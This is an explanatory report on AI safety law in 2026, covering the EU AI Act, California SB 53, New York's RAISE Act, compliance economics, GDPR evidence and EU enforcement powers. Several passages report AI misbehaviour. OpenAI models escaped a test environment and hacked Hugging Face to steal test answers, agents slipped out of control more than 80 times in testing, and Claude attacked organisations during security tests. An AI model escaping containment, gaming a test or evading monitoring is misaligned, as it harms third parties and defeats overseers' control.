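# How AI safety regulation affects projects that do not comply: market access, release dates and industry standards

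## What counts as a non-compliant AI project

AI safety regulation is the set of binding rules meant to prevent serious harm by governing how companies build, test, document, release or monitor AI systems. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law on the most powerful models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December. Before these laws, the large AI companies mostly wrote their own safety rules and could change them without breaking any law made for AI.

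A developer that ignores AI safety laws may lose customers because an authority takes its product off the market. It may release the product later than planned, or build the next one more slowly. It may also change its practices, move the product to another country, or pay a fine and carry on as before. Telling these outcomes apart in real cases requires a fairly strict definition of non-compliance, because people often use the word for any AI system they consider dangerous.

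A non-compliant project is an AI model or product whose developer does not meet a legal duty that applies to it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that at the end of September 2026 the leaders of the largest US AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, joined President Trump in signing a statement of principles on safety. Because these commitments are voluntary, a company that broke them would not become non-compliant.

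The duty must also apply to that developer in that place on that date. For example, a large developer might discover a serious incident that puts nobody in imminent danger and report it ten days later. In December 2026 that would be lawful in California, which allows 15 days. From 1 January 2027 the same report would be a week late in New York, where the limit is 72 hours.

Legislative scrutiny is a different kind of pressure, consisting of hearings, inquiries, formal questions and pending bills that examine developers' safety practices, whether or not a law follows. It may give a company good reason to change its practices, but a company cannot violate a bill that has not become law. For example, Illinois has enacted a law that will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, while a Michigan bill with a similar requirement is still far from final approval.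 A large developer that never hires an auditor will therefore violate Illinois law, but it will violate Michigan law only if the bill passes.

### Unsafe, unregulated and withheld models

A developer can break safety law with a model that has harmed nobody, for instance by publishing a mandatory report late. A model can also cause harm without its developer breaking safety law. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other an unreleased, more capable system.

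A lawyer could argue either way about whether a model that cheats in a hacking test by hacking a real company breaks California's AI safety law, SB 53, though hardly anyone would call that behaviour safe. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

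Other models are unregulated, however dangerous they may be. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, so a model trained with half that amount falls outside the law. Legislators wrote in the statute's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk too, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

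Developers also hold models back by choice. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates that decision before any federal restriction on the model. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. The law then kept some customers from using the models, but not because Anthropic had breached a safety duty. Anyone who counts missing or late models as evidence that safety law affects releases needs to exclude cases like this first.

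### The main rules in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The EU regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. California and New York regulate frontier developers, and the US federal government reviews models only if the developer agrees.

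| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Can the authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market. Stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | All providers: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training content. Systemic risk: assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes. Release needs no prior approval, but the AI Office can restrict or recall a model |
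| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only if revenue passed $500 million in the previous year | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, with a more detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on file | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Not directly. A large developer may not operate without the statement, but the sanction is the daily fine |
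| Voluntary US federal review (2026) | Developers that choose to take part | Give the government access to a model before release | None | No |

The EU's rules have the widest reach. Their threshold is a tenth of the American one, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that the AI Office may also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The model trained with half of 10^26 operations, which California's law does not cover, would be subject to the EU's strictest duties if its developer offered it in the EU. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the penalty figures of €15 million and 3% for the Act's transparency rules, such as labels on deepfakes. Article 101 of the Act sets the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the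 EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and those that decline to sign it, as Meta did, have to prove compliance another way.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to "implement, comply with" and publish it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessments and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also cover dangers from models that the company uses only internally, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of those dangers every three months. The developer largely decides what to promise on each subject, whereas a conventional safety standard would fix a level of safety, but breaking a published promise violates the statute. The developer may change the framework, but must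 publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

SB 53's penalty clause names only large developers. Developers that pass the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million still have to publish a basic report with each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A smaller company can therefore be non-compliant under SB 53 without facing the fine that the law provides. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, limits its main penalties in the same way.

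That rewriting brought New York close to California on most points. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. New York kept one requirement that California lacks, which is that no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contact persons. The requirement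 resembles a licence, except that the state's financial regulator, which receives the statements, has no power under that section to refuse one on safety grounds. A developer that never filed would owe $365,000 after a year, in addition to its share of the regulator's costs.

The last column has "no" entries partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill, which companies fought, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework for access before release, and the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

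### A disputed case: GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 binds companies to documents they wrote themselves, so it can be hard to say whether a project complies. The first public dispute over compliance began five weeks after the law took effect.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, its published system for rating dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate a cyberattack, but treated it as high-risk as a precaution. The company added safety training and automated monitoring, and restricted access to the most advanced functions.

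The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read OpenAI's framework as also requiring safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated "high". These would protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group objected that these safeguards were missing, because it found no evidence that OpenAI had put them in place before release. If it had not, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, and under SB 53 that alone is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.

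OpenAI denied violating California's AI safety law, as reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It conceded that the wording of the framework was "ambiguous", but said the framework required the extra safeguards only where high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The safety report that accompanied the model included a statement to that effect. OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

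Critics attacked both parts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt about the wording before the release. OpenAI had also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. This last point seems the most damaging, because if a safeguard depends on a capability that the developer cannot measure reliably, the developer has considerable freedom to decide when the safeguard applies.

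SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so an honest misreading by OpenAI could be a defense to a charge of misleading the public but not to a charge of skipping the safeguards. The law leaves other questions open, such as whether a clarification in a safety report is a material change to the framework, which would need a published justification. A court would have to decide these questions, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties cannot sue over a breach, apart from certain employees whom a developer punishes for speaking up.

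In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed. Under the definition above, the model is an alleged non-compliant project. OpenAI's framework was probably loose enough to leave in doubt whether the model complied, which is a problem for a law that relies on such frameworks.

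Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, raised the allegation again in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that the models involved had clearly shown long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The question is fair for those models, but his argument does not prove much about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older system that OpenAI had tested months before.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, and sued the company on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is a claim for the penalties in SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents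 more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's response that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state may have had practical reasons for its choice of law. It is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's $1 million. But Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that it also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the conduct. SB 53 offers the Attorney General neither remedy. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI's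 work on frontier models without third-party oversight. So a "no" in the table means that the AI statute itself gives no power to stop a release. A state can still go to court under older, more general law, but it has to persuade a judge.

### The argument for regulation as a brake

Supporters of safety regulation often hope for more than better paperwork. They expect that developers who ignore the rules will lose sales or time, and that dangerous AI development will slow down as a result. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

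1. Developers expect the authorities to enforce the rule.
2. A breach costs the developer more than compliance would.
3. The sanction removes sales or postpones release.
4. Lost sales or lost time slow the development of new models.
5. The developer cannot avoid the rule, for example by moving, by concealing the product or by using the model only inside the company.
6. Rivals do not fill the gap with something equally unsafe.

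Regulation can affect one part of a non-compliant project and leave others unchanged. A developer may expect a fine and treat it as a minor expense. Under SB 53, for example, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. A fine may also hurt the developer without taking its product off the market, and a product may reach customers six months late while the developer trains its successor on schedule.

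The number of premises needed depends on the conclusion. The most modest conclusion is that developers will change their practices to meet the rule. This requires that they expect enforcement, find a breach more expensive than compliance, and have no easy way around the rule. It doesn't require any project to lose sales or be delayed, so a law that imposes fines but can't stop a release can still work in this limited sense.

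The claim that regulation leads to fewer unsafe products in one country is larger, but it does not depend on the whole list either. If an authority takes an unsafe model off the national market, the model must be truly unavailable there, and local customers must not switch to an equally unsafe substitute. It does not matter whether the developer expected the order or had calculated its cost, whether the lost sales slow the company's research, or what it sells abroad.

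To show that a rule slows a particular company's work on its next model, one also has to show how lost sales or time affect the pace of its research. That link is weaker where investors rather than customers pay for training, or where the company earns most of its money in places where the rule does not apply.

Dangerous development slows worldwide only if all six premises hold, some of them in a much stronger form. The developer must be unable to escape the rule anywhere in the world, not just within one country. Rivals everywhere, including those in countries with no comparable law, must refrain from building the same capability at the same speed. The expectation of enforcement also becomes essential, because no authority can sanction every developer in turn. Most of the slowdown would have to come from companies that hold back before anyone forces them to.

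Every version of the argument in which regulation improves safety assumes that the rule singles out dangerous projects. The laws in force do this only in part, because they mostly check whether a developer has followed a procedure. The strictest requirement of this kind in American state law is the annual audit in Illinois. By METR's reading, even that audit will establish only whether a company wrote, published and followed its framework, so a company that did all three would pass even if its models were dangerous.

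## What it costs to comply and what it costs to refuse

A developer that cares only about profit will obey a safety law if obeying costs less than it expects to lose by breaking the law. The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its standard form in 1968, in an essay that covers everything from murder to traffic violations. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. Offenders have different costs and benefits from other people, but not necessarily different motives. For an AI company facing a safety rule, the comparison is:

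Comply if C < p × (F + S)

- C is the cost of compliance: staff, tests, outside evaluators and any profit lost because the work delays a release. It leaves out whatever the company would have spent without the law.
- p is the probability that an authority discovers the breach, proves it and imposes a sanction.
- F is the fine.
- S is the profit on the sales that the developer loses when the authority acts, for instance because it takes the model off the market.

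Becker's model has a single term for the whole cost of punishment, labelled f in Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*. It is useful here to separate the fine from the lost sales, because California's SB 53 provides only for a fine, while under the EU's AI Act the authority can also restrict or recall a model. A developer can also leave the market, which is the cheapest choice if the product earns less there than either compliance or the expected sanction would cost.

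The probability p is the hardest term to estimate. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state may therefore enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The state can still learn of violations from employees, because SB 53 bars developers from punishing those who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

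In the EU, a panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. The Commission's powers date only from August 2026, so developers have almost no record to judge how often it will use them.

### Two invented firms

Suppose one developer has $600 million in annual revenue and another has $50 billion. Both must spend an extra $10 million a year to comply, and both estimate a 20% chance that the AI Office will catch and sanction them if they don't. Each earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and keeps half of that as profit. If the AI Office acts, it imposes the maximum fine and keeps the model off the EU market for a year. All these numbers are hypothetical, and for simplicity one euro equals one dollar.

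| | Firm with $600 million | Firm with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | $10 million (1.7% of revenue) | $10 million (0.02% of revenue) |
| Maximum fine under SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected fine under SB 53 (20% of the maximum) | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Maximum fine under the AI Act | $18 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected fine under the AI Act | $3.6 million | $300 million |
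| Profit lost in a year outside the EU market | $60 million | $5 billion |
| Expected loss of profit | $12 million | $1 billion |

SB 53's fine is too small to give either firm a financial reason to spend the $10 million on compliance. The larger firm takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Even if it were certain to be fined, it would save money by breaking the law, unless a court counted at least ten separate violations.

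The AI Act's fine of 3% of turnover changes the larger firm's decision. Its expected fine is 30 times the cost of compliance, and would still exceed that cost if the chance of a sanction fell to 1%. The smaller firm's expected fine is $3.6 million, less than the $10 million it would save by refusing, because the fine shrinks with revenue while compliance costs stay the same. But when the risk of losing European customers is included, the smaller firm expects to lose $15.6 million by refusing, so it complies. For both firms, the expected loss of sales is more than three times the expected fine.

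The result depends heavily on what compliance involves. Suppose the larger firm had to delay for three months a model that would have added 10% to its revenue. At the same profit margin, the delay would cost it $625 million, about twice the expected fine. It would then comply only because it also stood to lose the European market. Assuming the maximum fine is also extreme. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that breaks the Act "intentionally or negligently", with a ceiling of 3%. SB 53 ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation.

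Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, so they also have some control over C. As Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, a company could promise almost nothing, or abandon an expensive promise by publishing an updated policy. A $1 million fine may therefore be enough to make a company publish a framework, which can be cheap, but not enough to make it keep a promise that has become expensive. The fine is also small compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent, since the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage is a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation.

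### What the formula leaves out

Real companies have other reasons to comply. A public finding that a developer broke safety law could drive away customers in places where the model remains legal. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in force, so people harmed by a model could still sue under ordinary liability law, where the act's $1 million limit does not apply. Investors may worry about lost customers and lawsuits, but they may also press for an early release. Employees who object to a decision not to comply can resign, and because the field depends on a small number of specialists, losing them could cost more than the fine.

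*To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews about 160 academic and other sources on why organisations abandon AI projects or never start them. It sorts the reasons into six groups, only one of which covers legal and regulatory concerns, including liability. The others include ethical concerns, shortages of money or expertise, and resistance from employees, users or activists. The paper also examines real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and finds that the reasons were often not ethical. A project that stops after a new law comes into force may therefore have stopped for another reason, such as poor performance or a client who lost interest.

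Most of the factors this formula omits probably make compliance more attractive. They may also explain why large developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them.

### Fixed costs and the price of frontier safety

In the example, both firms have the same compliance bill because many duties have fixed costs. A company has to write a safety framework, set up a system for reporting incidents and test a model for dangerous capabilities whether it has ten thousand customers or a hundred million. The bill in the example takes 83 times as large a share of the smaller firm's revenue. Some costs rise with size, since a company that releases more models must write more reports, but they rarely rise in proportion to revenue.

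There seems to be no public estimate of what SB 53 or the AI Act costs a frontier laboratory. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers state spending, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules. The nearest figures come from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and concern a much simpler duty, the risk assessments required by California's new privacy rules. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* asked chatbots to act as compliance officers at companies subject to those rules. Claude and Grok projected 400 to 580 hours of work for the first year, compared with an official estimate of 120, and 150 to 240 hours for later years, compared with 18 to 36.

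Estimates from chatbots playing compliance officers are weak evidence, and the author calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Even the highest estimate would come to only $116,000 at $200 an hour. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or protecting its weights from theft, must cost far more. The $10 million in the example would pay for 20 specialists at $500,000 each. That seems a plausible size for a compliance team, but it is a guess.

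The extra cost of SB 53 seems modest for the companies it covers. The legislators found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, which means much of the spending came before the law. SB 53 also lets developers include the required report in the "system card" that usually accompanies a new model. Supporters quoted in a California Legislature analysis said these companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. Ten million dollars would be about 3% of a $300 million training budget.

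Regulation may also save companies some money. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that well-designed ones often help innovation. He draws partly on environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. That makes large losses from AI rules less likely than their critics suggest, although reducing a factory's emissions is not closely comparable to testing a model for deception.

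### Apps and websites under the GDPR

Better data exist for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Its fines resemble the AI Act's, with a maximum of 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. It applies to companies of every size that process the personal data of people in the EU.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from mid-2016 to autumn 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect. Over the surrounding year, the store lost 1.4 million apps, about 1.1 million more than usual, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

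The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3.3%. The fall in new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the missing launches probably included many future successes. Janßen and colleagues used a model of consumer demand to estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to users by about a third. This estimate excludes any gains in privacy.

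The claim that the GDPR caused existing apps to disappear is weaker than the claim that it kept new apps from arriving. According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), Google was removing apps from its store at the time because they did not meet newer technical standards, a requirement it had announced in December 2017. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had been removing outdated apps for years, showed no similar drop.

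Janßen and colleagues knew of other Google policies but judged that their timing did not fit. They also found that 29.7% of apps requesting sensitive data disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. The GDPR could explain that difference, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, and the figures for six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7% to 50%. This comparison does not show which explanation is right, because the GDPR covers foreign apps with European users and Google could also have been removing apps worldwide.

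The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the GDPR affected every group of apps, so the study cannot show how much of the fall would have happened without it.

The most direct evidence on firms that left because they could not comply is a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the effect because it missed developers that had gone out of business. It also doesn't separate developers that could not comply from those that could have but decided the app was not worth the expense. The store data are even less specific, because they do not record whether the developer or Google removed an app, or whether the app broke the law.

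*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, video and visitor statistics. These vendors often receive personal data, so a website can reduce its legal risk by using fewer of them. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between late May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

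By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall. They persisted only in advertising, the category regulators had examined most closely, where vendor use was still 6% below its starting level. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the resources to do their work. A natural explanation is that websites prepared for enforcement, saw little of it and lowered their estimate of p. Johnson and colleagues could not confirm this, because vendor use had been growing for years and might have recovered anyway.

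Another of their results matches the deterrence formula. Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than those with a large share. The researchers suspect this is because the fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site with few European visitors had little to gain from using vendors for them, but it risked a fine based on all its revenue.

This study cannot show that vendors left the market because they failed to comply. The researchers observed which vendors a website contacted, and a vendor that lost one website could still serve others. They did not measure whether the vendors websites dropped were less compliant than those they kept. They also had only one scan from before the law and no unaffected group for comparison, so the result for the first week is much more reliable than the later ones.

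### Do large companies benefit from the rules?

If compliance costs weigh more on small firms, a large company might welcome them. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in 1983 that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then have to charge more or sell less, and the dominant firm may gain more from this than it spends. In the same year, Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe the alliances that can produce such rules. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, were glad to see the legal shops close. In AI policy, critics cast safety groups as the Baptists and the largest laboratories as the bootleggers.

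SB 53 seems to fit this description only partly. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). But two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. To address these objections, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030. Companies trying to burden their smaller rivals would have wanted the lower threshold and the audits. Anthropic may still have expected some advantage, but the industry as a whole seems to have been trying to reduce its own costs.

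Supporters of the law reply that the thresholds exempt small firms. This is largely true for start-ups in California, because the main duties apply only to companies that exceed both thresholds. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a large company cannot avoid the main duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

But the thresholds give little relief to the firms most likely to challenge the leaders. Start-ups with no frontier model are not yet serious rivals to a company with $50 billion in revenue. A developer with $600 million might be, but SB 53 gives it the same duties as the larger company. When a developer's revenue passes $500 million, its compliance costs can jump from almost nothing to, in the example, 2% of revenue. A fast-growing company can probably bear that, but it is still at a disadvantage against the leaders.

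The reply is weaker in the EU, where the stricter duties depend mainly on computing power. The €15 million alternative also makes the maximum fine heavier for small providers. The fine can reach 3% of turnover for a company with revenue of €500 million and 15% for one with revenue of €100 million.

A small developer that is exempt from a law can still lose business if customers prefer well-known suppliers because they expect them to be legally safer, as websites may have done in 2018. The GDPR had no exemption like SB 53's, so the rise in concentration among website vendors may overstate what would happen in AI, but it is still a reason to doubt that a legal threshold alone protects small competitors.

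Exemptions also reduce safety. The Chamber of Progress has warned that a rule based on computing power could cover harmless systems and miss smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Lowering the thresholds would cover more of those smaller models but would also impose fixed costs on the companies least able to pay them.

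## Losing access to a market

In principle, removal from the European market can be the heaviest sanction a provider of general-purpose AI models faces, because losing European customers for a year can cost it more than the AI Act's maximum fine for breaking the rules on those models. Authorities have blocked several AI products since 2023, but they used privacy and communications law, and most of the blocks lasted only days or weeks.

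A project loses market access when a legal measure prevents its developer from offering it to customers in a given place. A fine alone does not do this, because the developer can pay and keep selling. A company also does not lose access when it withdraws an unprofitable product or chooses to launch late in a country whose rules it dislikes. No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April 2026, so that was a limited release rather than a loss of market access.

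Developers often switch the product off themselves. For example, an authority may order a company to stop processing personal data, and the company may decide that the only quick way to comply is to block access across the whole country. This still counts as losing access if the product would have stayed on sale without the order. The loss can also be partial, as when an authority stops new downloads of an app but lets existing users keep using it.

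### How the EU can remove a model

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking their duties and to take their models off the market, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Those duties had already applied for a year. Models on sale in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an older model may lawfully lack the paperwork a new one needs.

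The AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these talks remain its first choice, but it may use its formal powers where they are not enough.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider must reply and is responsible for mistakes even if its lawyers write the response. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring the request even if the model meets every rule.

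If a provider's answers do not show whether it complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint outside experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted less than two weeks before the powers began, lets evaluators ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may receive the same access as the provider's employees. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off any logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't study the tests and prepare its next model for them.

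The Commission can then request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with the basic duties, such as documentation and the copyright policy;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

A restriction limits how the provider may offer the model. As the Act generally uses the terms, a withdrawal stops a product from reaching more customers, while a recall also takes it back from existing customers or disables it for them.

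The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal without an evaluation if the withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would probably still evaluate the model first, because a provider could challenge a badly supported decision in court.

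A provider could also refuse to withdraw. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and a provider that ignores the request can be fined up to the same maximum as for any other breach of these rules. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that earns most of its profit in Europe might find it cheaper to pay once than to leave, although the Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing.

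The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens any proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning evidence that looks sufficient before a full investigation.

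The provider of a model with systemic risk can also settle the case by negotiation. If it offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks the commitments or if they turn out not to work.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A legal commentary on Mondaq wrongly gives the date as 29 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August a Commission spokesman's statement that more than 30 companies had been contacted. The later date may come from a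 LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the last weekend of August.

In October Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The Mondaq commentary gives a figure of more than 30 for the copyright group alone, but that is probably the total for both groups.

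According to the same commentary, the copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Failure to publish is easy to establish, because the Commission only has to check whether a summary exists. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and on these the Commission will have to judge whether a company has done enough.

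The European Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests, because a testing partner had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

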